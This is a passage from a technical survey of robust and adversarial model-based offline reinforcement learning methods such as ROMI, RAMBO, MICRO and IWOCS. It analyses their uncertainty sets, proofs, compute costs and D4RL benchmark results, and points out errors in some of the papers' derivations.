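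The opponent chooses z separately for every state and action, so the set is rectangular and too pessimistic in the usual way. With 17 state variables, all 17 errors can reach their limits at once, at every step. The set is also too narrow in one respect, because z shifts only the average next state, not the noise. If a gripper occasionally drops an object and the model's noise doesn't include such drops, the opponent can't introduce them.

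RH-UCRL itself learns online, and it also trains an adversary that stands for disturbances at deployment, such as a slippery road. In each episode t, the agent is optimistic about what the model doesn't know and pessimistic about the disturbances:

π_t = the policy π that maximises: the minimum over adversaries π̄ of: the maximum over z of V(π, π̄, z)

The agent then chooses the adversary π̄_t by minimising the value of π_t over both π̄ and z. It runs π_t and π̄_t together in the real system and adds the results to its data. Optimism about z leads it to try situations where the model is uncertain. At the end, it compares the pessimistic values it has already calculated and returns the policy with the highest one.

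Curi and colleagues measure success by robust regret,

R_T = sum over episodes t = 1 to T of [ min over π̄ of V(π\*, π̄) − min over π̄ of V(π_t, π̄) ]

where the values are those in the real environment and π\* is the best robust policy. They prove that R_T grows more slowly than T, for example when a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model of smooth functions) describes the dynamics. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero. The proof assumes that the agent solves each max-min problem exactly, while the practical version trains neural networks by gradient steps.

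The pendulum experiment shows why RH-UCRL needs both optimism and an adversary. An agent that didn't explore never learned to swing the pendulum up. One that explored without an adversary did learn, but its performance dropped sharply as the disturbances grew. RH-UCRL performed better under strong disturbances.

The regret guarantee doesn't apply to offline learning, because it relies on trying uncertain actions and harmful disturbances in the real system. An offline agent could keep the pessimistic half and minimise over z, but it would need correct margins of error far from the data. Curi and colleagues suggest recalibrating a neural network's one-step predictions, but recorded data can't show whether the recalibrated margins are right in situations the data don't contain.

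### Picking the k-th worst of N candidates

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, start from a belief, which is a probability distribution over models. At each simulated step, the agent draws N candidate next-state distributions from the belief. The opponent ranks them by expected next-state value and picks the k-th lowest. The update for the value of an action is

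new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average over draws of [ the k-th lowest expected next-state value among the N candidates ]

Like the robust Bellman update, it is a contraction, so repeating it always converges. The opponent's whole search consists of sorting N numbers.

Suppose N = 5 and the belief about the expected next-state value is uniform between 0 and 10. Averaging over the belief gives 5. The table shows how the result changes with k.

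| k | Average value of the chosen candidate | Part of the belief with the most weight | Chance of choosing from the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | Lowest value | 41% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 25th percentile | 8% |
| 3 | 5.0 | Median | 0.9% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 75th percentile | 0.05% |
| 5 | 8.3 | Highest value | 0.001% |

Guo and colleagues prove that values rise with k and fall with N in general. They also show that the game is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with a reweighted belief. Each model's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to

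F^(k−1) · (1 − F)^(N−k)

where F is the share of the belief that gives a lower next-state value. This factor is largest at F = (k − 1)/(N − 1). With N = k = 1, the agent simply averages over its belief. As N grows with k/N fixed, the weight concentrates on a single percentile, as in a standard robust problem whose uncertainty set adapts to the policy.

Setting k above 1 gives little weight to the very worst models. The experiments use N = 10 and k = 2, so if a model has 1% of the belief and is worse than all the others, the opponent picks it only 0.4% of the time, which is less than half its weight in a plain average. With k = 1, the opponent would pick it 9.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues want to avoid fixating on one pessimistic model. Giving the extreme model so little weight is sensible if it is just a badly trained network, but dangerous if it is the only one that predicts a real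 disaster.

Redrawing the candidates at every step also understates the effect of model errors that would persist in reality. Suppose the belief assigns a 10% probability to a slippery floor, on which the robot loses 1 point per step for 100 steps. A slippery floor stays slippery, so the true worst case is a loss of 100 points. With N = 10 and k = 2, the opponent can make the floor slippery in only 26% of steps on average, so the agent expects to lose 26 points.

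In their experiments, Guo and colleagues used a belief that gave equal weight to 100 neural networks trained on the same data. Their method averaged 88.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 85.2 for EDAC and 65.1 for MOReL. Guo and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset, while EDAC's settings varied. Training took about 73 seconds per 1,000 updates on one graphics card, or 20 to 41 hours for the one to two million updates in a run.

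They also varied k with N fixed at 10. The table covers the three medium datasets. Each pair gives the policy's score in the game against the opponent, then its score in the real environment.

| k | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 / 106.2 | 33.3 / 82.6 | 63.1 / 70.7 |
| 2 | 105.2 / 106.8 | 77.2 / 94.2 | 67.3 / 75.6 |
| 3 | 106.6 / 90.8 | 82.5 / 105.1 | 70.1 / 77.3 |

With k = 1 or 2, the game score was below the real one for all three robots, as a pessimistic estimate should be. Raising k to 3 improved the walker and the cheetah, but the hopper's policy got worse and its game score became too high. Reducing N to 5 with k = 2 had the same effect. An offline agent has only the game scores. The hopper's game score rose slightly as its real performance fell, so the problem would not have shown up in them.

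### Choosing among sampled states

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme in a method called MORAL. MORAL also trains 100 networks and has the opponent pick the second worst of 10 candidates. It adds a penalty like MOPO's, which lowers the reward by half the largest spread that any network predicts. Simulated runs continue until they reach a terminal state, so the user doesn't have to choose their length.

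Guo and colleagues' opponent ranks whole distributions by their expected value, while MORAL's candidates are individual next states drawn from the networks. Suppose all 100 networks agree that the next state's value follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. There is then no model uncertainty, and Guo and colleagues' method would use 5. The second-lowest of 10 draws from this curve averages 4.0, so MORAL's agent also becomes pessimistic about ordinary bad luck, which the max-min objective averages over.

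Cao and colleagues report that their method, MORAL, averages 86.3 on 15 datasets, against 83.5 when they reran Guo and colleagues' method with its public code. But Guo and colleagues' published scores on the same datasets average 86.1, so MORAL's advantage may come from the lower scores in the rerun.

On 12 of the datasets, MORAL averaged 80.0 with all its parts, 72.7 without the penalty and 32.7 without the opponent. The drop to 32.7 overstates how much an opponent helps in general, since RAMBO without adversarial updates averages 57.9 on the same datasets. RAMBO probably depends less on an opponent because its simulated runs last only a few steps, while MORAL's long runs give model errors more time to build up.

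In both methods, the opponent can only choose among the networks' predictions. If all 100 networks make the same mistake because nothing in the data contradicts it, the opponent can't correct it.

### Predicting the worst state nearby

ROMI, the method from *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, moves the choice into the training of the model. It drops the model gradient, which Qiao and colleagues blame for RAMBO's instability, and sets a target for each recorded transition instead. The agent draws ten states within a distance ξ of the recorded next state, estimates their values, and takes the lowest as the target. The loss is

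L = average over recorded transitions of (average value of the model's predicted next states − target)²

Suppose a recorded next state is worth 8 and the lowest-valued of the ten nearby states is worth 6.5. If the model's predictions are worth 8 on average, the squared error is 2.25. It falls to 0 when they average 6.5 and rises to 2.25 again when they average 5. RAMBO's adversarial term keeps falling as the value falls, whereas this loss penalizes the model for going below the target of 6.5.

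L depends only on values, so a model could reduce it by predicting a completely different state that happens to be worth 6.5. ROMI therefore doesn't train the model on L directly. A second network assigns a weight w between 0.5 and 2 to each recorded transition, and training has two levels:

1. At the inner level, the model minimises the weighted maximum-likelihood loss, −average of w · ln P(s′|s, a).
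2. At the outer level, the weighting network changes the weights so that the updated model has a lower L. If making a transition more likely would lower L, its weight rises.

Qiao and colleagues compared this scheme with training on L alone on two datasets. The weighting reduced prediction errors at every length of simulated run and improved the scores.

The published formulas contain a sign error. The main text omits the minus sign from the inner loss. The pseudocode includes it but uses an outer gradient derived without it, so implementing the pseudocode as printed would move the weights in the wrong direction.

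The limits on the weights also limit the pessimism. If an action led to a good and a bad outcome equally often, weights of 0.5 and 2 would raise the probability of the bad outcome from 50% to at most 80%. If every state-action pair occurred only once, a flexible enough network could fit all the records exactly, whatever their weights, and no pessimism would remain. In practice, a network uses the same parameters for different situations, so weighting the records has some effect. But a larger ξ only lowers the target, and the model may be unable to reach it. This probably helps explain why ROMI stays stable when ξ is large.

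### An error in ROMI's formula

Qiao and colleagues derive the target from an uncertainty set defined by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The set contains every model whose average distance from the fitted model is at most ξ. They state that

lowest expected value in the set = average over fitted next states s′ of [ lowest value within distance ξ of s′ ]

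The right side describes an opponent that moves every possible next state by at most ξ. The set allows this because the average distance is then also at most ξ. But the set also allows the opponent to move a few next states much further and leave the others in place, so the right side is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

Suppose the model predicts that a robot will stop 1 metre from the edge of a platform. Every position on the platform is worth 10, falling off is worth 0, and ξ is 0.2 metres. Moving the robot by 0.2 metres leaves it on the platform, so the right side is 10. But the opponent can leave 80% of the probability where it is and move the other 20% over the edge. The average distance moved is still 0.2 metres, and the expected value is 8.

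For a single state and action, the correct minimum is

maximum over c ≥ 0 of: average over s′ of [ lowest over ŝ of V(ŝ) + c · distance(ŝ, s′) ] − cξ

where c is a price per metre of movement. In the example, the expression equals 10 − 0.2c for c above 10 and 0.8c for c below 10, so its maximum is 8, at c = 10. Qiao and colleagues reach this expression in their proof, but then equate it with the right side of their formula without justification. The two do agree when the value falls evenly with distance. They would also agree if the set limited the largest distance instead of the average.

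The gap can be larger in a full task, because ROMI's set averages the distance over all recorded states and actions. As with CPPO's shared budget, the opponent could concentrate all of the allowed distance on a few of them. ROMI's target therefore leaves out rare, large jumps such as falls, which are often what a robot's designer fears most. Like most of these methods, ROMI also treats the reward function as known, so the opponent can't exploit errors in predicted rewards.

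Sampling makes the target even less pessimistic, because ten random points are unlikely to include the worst one. The cheetah has 17 state variables. If the value falls at a constant rate in one direction, the worst of ten points drawn uniformly from the ball gives only about a third of the full drop on average.

Qiao and colleagues also prove bounds on how far the learned values can be from the true ones. But the proof of the upper bound compares the learned values with the policy's values in the fitted model, not in the real environment, so it doesn't rule out model exploitation.

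### ROMI's results

ROMI scored a total of 953.5 on the 12 MuJoCo datasets from D4RL, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO after the same number of training steps. Count-MORL, which lowers values where it estimates that the data contain few visits, scored 927.5. On two of the datasets, Qiao and colleagues varied ξ from 0.01 to 10. Larger sets gave lower value estimates, as intended, and training remained stable even at ξ = 10. RAMBO's weight did not allow such gradual control in their tests.

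The evidence that ROMI's pessimism caused the higher scores is weaker. About half of the 149-point gain over RAMBO came from the walker, where RAMBO's training often fails. The chosen ξ for all four walker datasets was 0.01, the smallest value tested, so the targets there probably differed little from the recorded next states. Removing the unstable model gradient may have helped more than the new target. The comparison doesn't include a run with ξ = 0, which would have tested this.

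Qiao and colleagues also tried four values of ξ on each dataset and kept the one that performed best, which requires information that an offline agent lacks. Guo and colleagues' scores on the same 12 datasets total 958.9 with a single setting, although half of their runs were twice as long.

ROMI also beat RAMBO on all nine datasets from NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data from more cautious policies, scoring 472.2 in total against RAMBO's 382.8. On the six AntMaze datasets, its scores add up to 190.9 out of 600 (the published total is 186.5). That is about twice RAMBO's 94.6 in the same comparison, but only half of IQL's total in Rigter and colleagues' comparison. The weighting network makes each training epoch about a quarter slower than RAMBO's.

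### Growing a list of worst models

Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS) separates the search for a harmful model from the training of the policy. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, start with a single model and repeat these steps:

1. Solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the newest model on the list. This gives the best value that each action can achieve there.
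2. For each state and action, take the lowest of these values over all the models on the list. The candidate policy chooses the action for which this minimum is highest.
3. Search the uncertainty set for the model in which the candidate policy does worst.
4. If the policy's value in that model matches the estimate from step 2, stop. Otherwise, add the model to the list.

Any standard algorithm can carry out step 1. The policy and the model never train against each other, so they can't get stuck in a cycle. Each model also stays fixed for a whole run, so a floor that is slippery at the start is still slippery at the end.

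The method relies on the order of the moves not mattering for rectangular sets. This means that the lowest optimal value across all the models equals the best worst-case value. As the list grows, the estimate from step 2 can only fall, but never below the best worst-case value, so stopping early gives an overestimate. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may also settle at too high a value.

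For example, suppose a robot can take a safe exit worth 0.6 or enter a corridor with two doors. One door is locked, and getting through the other is worth 1. The robot doesn't know which door is locked, so there are two models, one for each possibility. In both models, an agent that knows which door is locked gets 1 from the corridor, so the lowest value for entering is 1 and the candidate policy enters. Each door has a minimum value of 0, and whichever one the policy picks is locked in the worst-case model. That model is already on the list, so IWOCS makes no further progress, even though the safe exit guarantees 0.6. The estimate in step 2 is wrong because it assumes that the robot will find out which door is locked before it has to choose.

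This set isn't rectangular, because exactly one door is locked. If the set also included a model with both doors locked, adding it to the list would make the robot take the safe exit. But step 3 might keep returning a model already on the list that is just as bad for the current policy.

Zouitine and colleagues estimate that IWOCS needs less computation than robust value iteration when finding the worst next-state distribution takes a lot of computation. They count step 3 as one such calculation per state-action pair. But finding the exact worst case for a fixed policy generally takes many sweeps over all the pairs, so IWOCS saves computation only if a less demanding search is good enough.

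In a small grid world with 25 possible wind strengths, IWOCS found the worst case after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration. Zouitine and colleagues then tested it on 11 MuJoCo tasks with two or three uncertain numbers, such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction, using an evolutionary search to look for the worst combination. The list's values are unreliable in states that the training runs didn't visit, so the policy ignored them there. If none were usable, it used a default policy trained on randomly chosen models.

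The worst-case scores are scaled so that 0 is the result of ordinary training in the default simulator and 1 is the result of M2TD3, which trains a policy and an adversary together. IWOCS averaged 1.88, and a version that searched a grid of parameter values averaged 2.04. Most of IWOCS's lead over M2TD3 came from the two hopper tasks, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64. On the other nine tasks IWOCS averaged 1.08, about the same as M2TD3, and it did worse than M2TD3 on both tasks with a four-legged robot.

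The search sometimes stopped too soon. On one version of a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, four of the ten runs ended after one round because the worst model was already on the list. The worst-case return in those runs was still 56,700, the same as for the default policy, compared with 68,800 to 74,600 in the other six.

These tests used a simulator with a few adjustable numbers, not a model learned from a fixed dataset. An offline agent could use IWOCS this way if it had a good physics simulator and could estimate a plausible range for each number from its data. The worst case it found would not include errors those numbers can't describe, such as a sticking joint. With a learned neural network, the list would keep policy training simple, but step 3 would again require searching over all the network's weights.

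## How do the methods compare in robustness, data and computing cost?

The methods with the strongest guarantees about the worst-case model work on small tasks with finite numbers of states, while those that can train walking robots have weak or no guarantees for the model they find. The papers also use different hardware, training lengths and baselines, so their published scores exaggerate the differences between the methods.

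### MICRO, a cheaper search

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MICRO*, avoid the cost of retraining the model. They fit an ensemble of networks once and then leave it alone. At each simulated step, one network supplies the next state s′, and the agent compares its value with the lowest value among the next states that all the networks predict. A weight β controls how far the agent moves towards this lowest value:

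value used = V(s′) − β · [V(s′) − lowest value among the predicted next states]

Suppose three networks predict next states worth 10, 8 and 5, and the simulated run uses the second network's prediction. The agent values the next state at 6.5 with β = 0.5 and at 5 with β = 1. In the theory, the agent corrects only simulated data, because recorded transitions come from the real environment.

MOBILE, a penalty method without an adversary, lowers the value by a multiple of the standard deviation of the networks' estimates, which is 2.1 in this example. MICRO's gap between the simulated next state and the worst one averages 2.7. Both penalties grow when the networks disagree about value, so MICRO resembles MOBILE more than it resembles RAMBO.

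Liu and colleagues derive their rule from a Wasserstein set, but the derivation contains the same mistake as ROMI's, so the rule also leaves out rare, large jumps.

Their theorem about the final policy is also weaker than CPPO's, because its bound on the loss includes the coverage coefficient of the learned policy as well as that of the comparison policy. If the learned policy exploits the models' errors in places that the data don't cover, its coefficient can be infinite, and then the bound doesn't limit the loss.

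### Guarantees and scale

The table gives costs relative to one RAMBO update where the published timings allow it.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Proved about the inner search | Proved about the final policy | Largest task tried | Cost per update | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration | Rectangular, given | Any accuracy | Near-best worst-case value | Small finite tasks | One sweep over all states | Size of set |
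| DRPG | Convex and rectangular, given | Error ε after about 1/ε² steps | Near-best worst-case value | 400 states (inner loop only) | A full inner search | Size of set, step sizes, tolerance |
| RAMBO | Penalty for poor fit | Nothing | Nothing for the practical algorithm | Four-legged robot in a maze | 1 | λ, run length |
| ARMOR | Penalty for poor fit | Nothing | With an exact solution, no worse than the reference | Robot hand | About 1 | β, κ |
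| ROMBRL | Average KL divergence up to ε | Convergence from a close enough start | With an exact solution, a bounded loss | Tokamak with 27 state variables | 1.1 | ε, learning rates |
| ROMI | States within ξ of the recorded ones | Nothing useful | No protection from model exploitation | Four-legged robot in a maze | 1.3 | ξ, run length, sample size |
| MICRO | Ensemble's predicted next states | Exact minimum of a short list | A bound that needs data on the learned policy | Walking robots | 0.4 | β |
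| Guo and colleagues' game | Draws from a belief over models | Exact choice from each draw | Equivalence to a task with a reweighted belief | Walking robots | 73 milliseconds | N, k |
| IWOCS | Simulator parameters, given | Nothing for the evolutionary search | Needs an exact search and a rectangular set | Humanoid robot | A training run per model | Parameter ranges |

The theorems for robust value iteration and DRPG apply to the algorithms as they are run. For ARMOR and ROMBRL, the theorems about the final policy assume an exact solution of the max-min problem, and nobody has shown that either training procedure reaches one. MICRO and Guo and colleagues' game find exact minima, but over lists of candidates that may omit the true worst case. None of the neural methods provides a proven lower bound on a policy's value on a real robot.

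ROMI's convergence theorem adds no information about whether training converges. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao et al.) states that the squared gradients of both ROMI losses fall in proportion to 1/√K after K training steps. The proof requires learning rates between c₂/√K and c₁/K, where c₁ and c₂ are constants, and such rates exist only while √K is at most c₁/c₂. For every K in that range, the theorem's final bound is larger than the limit on the gradients that the proof assumes at the start.

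### Running times and memory

Only measurements from the same paper allow a fair comparison of speed. Chen and colleagues timed ROMBRL, RAMBO and MOBILE on a V100 graphics card, and Qiao and colleagues timed ROMI and RAMBO on an RTX A6000.

| Method | Graphics card | Time for 1,000 updates | Relative to RAMBO | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | V100 | 31.9 s | 1.13 | 1.6 GB |
| RAMBO | V100 | 28.1 s | 1 | 1.6 GB |
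| MOBILE | V100 | 18.0 s | 0.64 | 1.6 GB |
| ROMI | RTX A6000 | 29.2 s | 1.26 | 3.3 GB |
| RAMBO | RTX A6000 | 23.1 s | 1 | 3.3 GB |

Chen and colleagues label their times as milliseconds per epoch, but a run of 3,000 epochs would then take less than two minutes. In the table, their times are assumed to be milliseconds per update, which puts their RAMBO figure close to Qiao and colleagues'. Qiao and colleagues' epochs are assumed to contain 1,000 updates. On these assumptions, a million updates take 8.8 hours for ROMBRL and 8.1 hours for ROMI, each on the graphics card used in its paper.

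ROMBRL's correction for the model's response adds only 13% to RAMBO's time and needs no extra memory. RAMBO retrains its model and takes 56% longer per update than MOBILE, which keeps its models fixed. Liu and colleagues report a larger saving for MICRO, which takes 13.2 hours per run compared with 35.5 for RAMBO. The extra computation is needed only during training, because the deployed robot runs just the policy.

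The 35.5 hours is an example of why run times from different papers are hard to compare. RAMBO's original runs took 24 to 30 hours for two million updates on half of a T4 card, while Qiao and colleagues' measurements imply 6.4 hours for one million on their card. ARMOR and RAMBO take roughly the same time per update after adjusting for hardware. ARMOR's runs took only six to seven hours because Bhardwaj and colleagues used a whole T4 and made half as many updates.

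Tuning can add more computing time than any of these differences between methods. RAMBO's original experiments covered three settings with five random seeds on 18 datasets, which makes 270 runs, or about 150 days on one graphics card. For ROMI, Qiao and colleagues chose among four values of ξ and two run lengths. Trying all eight combinations once would take about 65 hours per dataset. Chen and colleagues kept ROMBRL's ε at 10 everywhere, so ROMBRL needs much less computing on a new task if that value suits the task.

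### Are the published scores comparable?

The next table gives mean D4RL scores on the nine MuJoCo datasets that aren't from random policies. Each column comes from a different paper, and the last row gives the score for that paper's own method.

| Method | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
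| MOBILE | – | 96.7 | 85.1 | 95.9 |
| CQL | 67.2 | – | 75.4 | 80.4 |
| MOPO | 42.1 | – | 78.3 | – |
| Own method | ARMOR 87.6 | MICRO 97.1 | ROMI 95.7 | ROMBRL 92.8 |

RAMBO's mean scores in its original paper and in Qiao and colleagues' rerun are close, partly because large differences on two hopper datasets happen to nearly cancel out. On the medium-replay dataset, RAMBO scored 96.6 in the original paper and 77.2 in the rerun. On the medium-expert dataset, it scored 83.3 in the original paper and 99.7 in the rerun.

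MOPO's mean score is nearly twice as high in some papers as in others. Bhardwaj and colleagues copied the scores from MOPO's original paper, which used an older version of the datasets with weaker data. The older datasets can't explain the whole gap, since RAMBO's original paper reports only 41.1 for MOPO on the newer version. Differences in code and settings probably explain most of it. A new method can therefore appear to beat MOPO by 40 points or by 10, depending on which published score it is compared with.

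For MOBILE, training length matters most. Qiao and colleagues stopped every method after one million updates, while MOBILE's original paper used three million. Three million is also the default in OfflineRL-Kit, the code library that supplied Chen and colleagues' scores without noise. MOBILE's mean score is about 11 points lower after the shorter training, and the three hopper datasets account for more than half the drop.

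ROMI's 10.6-point lead over MOBILE therefore shows that ROMI learns faster per update, but not that it ends up with a better policy, because its score after one million updates is almost the same as MOBILE's after the full training. Giving both methods three million updates would show whether ROMI's final policy is better.

Based on the combined ratios from the two sets of timings, a ROMI update takes about twice as long as a MOBILE update. One million ROMI updates thus take about as long as two million MOBILE updates, and MOBILE's full training takes about 50% longer than ROMI's. ROMI still seems somewhat more efficient, but its advantage in computing time is much smaller than its advantage in number of updates, and the time advantage disappears if the user has to tune ξ.

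MICRO's lead of 0.4 points over MOBILE is too small to show that it performs better. Qiao and colleagues' paper gives two scores for ROMI on the cheetah's medium-expert dataset, 104.5 and 108.5, apparently with the same settings. That four-point difference on one dataset is enough to move a nine-dataset mean by about 0.4. MICRO's paper also copies the other methods' scores from their original papers, so its comparison doesn't control for training length.

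On standard tests, a well-tuned uncertainty penalty does as well as an adversarial model. To justify searching for the worst-case model, researchers need results from tests in which the environment changes, or from tasks in which rare failures matter more than average performance.

### Tests with changed physics and false observations

Liu and colleagues tested trained policies for the cheetah, hopper and walker in simulators, varying gravity from 0.5 to 5 times its normal value and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times. They report that MICRO performed much better than RAMBO and MOBILE, especially on the walker, but the size of the advantage is hard to judge because they present the results as colour maps.

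Unlike the random noise in ROMBRL's tests, these changes don't cancel out over a run, but they don't test the methods' guarantees. A model with doubled gravity fits the recorded data badly, so an adversary limited to models that fit the data would never choose it during training. At the highest settings, the robot's motors may also be too weak for any policy to succeed.

MICRO's advantage over MOBILE is surprising because their penalties are so similar. It could come from using the worst prediction instead of the standard deviation, from a larger penalty weight, or from other training settings. Running MOBILE with several penalty weights would help separate these explanations.

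A second set of tests left the physics alone and gave the policy slightly false observations. Liu and colleagues used three kinds of attack:

- The random attack picks any false state within a distance ε of the true one.
- The action attack picks the false state that changes the policy's choice of action the most.
- The value attack picks the false state that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state.

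On the walker, with ε between 0 and 0.2, MICRO did better than RAMBO and MOBILE under the random and action attacks, but RAMBO did better than MICRO under strong value attacks. The value attack is the closest of the three to a worst-case search because it directly searches for harmful perturbations, so this result is some evidence that training against an adversarial model gives protection that MICRO's short list doesn't.

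The evidence is limited because the value attack relies on estimated values. If the attack uses each agent's own critic, an agent with an inaccurate critic faces a weaker attack and may look more robust than it is. A fairer test would attack all three policies using either one separately trained critic or a new adversary trained on the real returns.

Robustness is useful only if a policy performs reasonably well, and a robust design doesn't guarantee that, even under mild disturbances. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 5% noise, RFQI, a model-free method designed for worst-case changes in the environment, averaged 30.9 over 12 datasets. TRACER, designed for corrupted training data, averaged 44.1. CQL, which has no special protection against either, averaged 60.7, and ROMBRL averaged 77.7.

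### What the methods need from data

Robust value iteration, DRPG and IWOCS start from a given uncertainty set. For example, an engineer might know that a floor's friction lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The algorithm then needs no dataset, and data helps only if the engineer uses it to narrow the range.

CPPO, RAMBO, ARMOR, ROMBRL, ROMI and MICRO have to build the set of models from recorded transitions. In CPPO's theory, the set shrinks as the data grow, but the practical methods mostly don't tie its size to the amount of data. ROMBRL's ε, ROMI's ξ and RAMBO's λ stay fixed unless the user changes them, so as more data improve the fitted model, the agent stays more pessimistic than the evidence justifies.

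MICRO adjusts automatically as the data grow, because its networks usually make more similar predictions and the gap between the simulated and the worst next state shrinks. But networks can also make similar predictions when they are all wrong, as the earlier measurements of ensembles showed.

The benchmark results reveal little about how much data each method needs, because the experiments rarely vary the amount. NeoRL offers 100, 1,000 or 10,000 recorded runs for each task, but Qiao and colleagues used only 1,000. On these data, which came from cautious policies, learning a model gave little or no advantage over CQL, a standard model-free method. ROMI's total score over the nine datasets was less than six points above CQL's 466.3, and RAMBO's was far below CQL's.

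ARMOR's results with a simulated hand depended heavily on the quality of the data. Its mean score was 106.4 on four tasks with expert data, such as hammering a nail and opening a door. Its mean was 1.5 on six datasets for hammering, opening a door and moving a ball, where the data came from human demonstrations or from a policy that imitated them. The model-free method with an adversarial critic also averaged 1.5 on those six datasets, so the adversarial model didn't make up for the weaker data.

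A good reference policy can supply information about good behaviour that the dataset lacks. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave ARMOR an expert reference along with the weaker data, it made clear progress on the same three tasks. For a user with little data and a controller that already works, comparing the new policy with that controller may help more than a better search for the worst-case model.

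### The case against explicit pessimism

MOBILE's success is an argument against searching for the worst-case model, but it doesn't count against pessimism, because MOBILE also penalises uncertainty. The Bayesian agent of Ni and colleagues is a challenge to pessimism itself, because it maximises its average value and adapts at deployment.

The choice of method depends partly on what the user wants to guarantee. Suppose a robot's usual gait earns a reward of 50 per run, and a new gait would earn either 20 or 100, but the data can't show which. The max-min rule selects the usual gait, because 50 is more than the new gait's worst case of 20. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret selects the new gait if it must select only one, because the new gait can be at most 30 worse than the best choice, compared with 50 for the usual gait. If both outcomes are equally likely, the new gait also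 has the higher average reward, at 60.

In online learning, these goals eventually lead to the same policy, because the agent can try the new gait and see how well it works. Offline, they remain different, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, and neither is better in general. Xiao and colleagues (2021) found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic algorithms have equally good worst-case regret in offline bandit problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues reply that regret is the wrong measure for the pessimistic algorithms in that comparison, because those algorithms maximise the worst-case return.

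Suppose the robot will make 100 runs. The usual gait earns 5,000 points in total. A robot that tries the new gait once and keeps it only if it works earns 10,000 points if it works and 4,970 if it doesn't. It risks 30 points for a chance to gain 5,000, and a max-min agent that can't adapt gives up that chance.

If a failed attempt breaks the robot, trying the new gait earns either 10,000 or 20, with an average of 5,010, so an agent that maximises the average would still try it. If the chance of success were 49% instead of 50%, the average would be about 4,910 and the agent would refuse. The data contain no information about the new gait, so this decision depends entirely on the probabilities the agent assumed at the start. A max-min agent doesn't need those probabilities, and it refuses in both cases.

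Standard benchmarks can't settle this disagreement. The simulator resets the robot undamaged after a fall, and scores are averaged over runs, so benchmarks favour agents that take risks that pay off on average and give no extra weight to irreversible damage. High scores without explicit pessimism would be a good reason to drop it for a recommendation system that can recover from a bad suggestion, but a weak one for a surgical robot.

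A user may also want to change the degree of pessimism after training. ROMI does not allow this because the user has to fix ξ in advance, which Qiao and colleagues list as a limitation. They cite other offline methods that allow adjustment at deployment. A robot with an adjustable policy could start cautiously and take more risks as its real runs rule out the harmful models.
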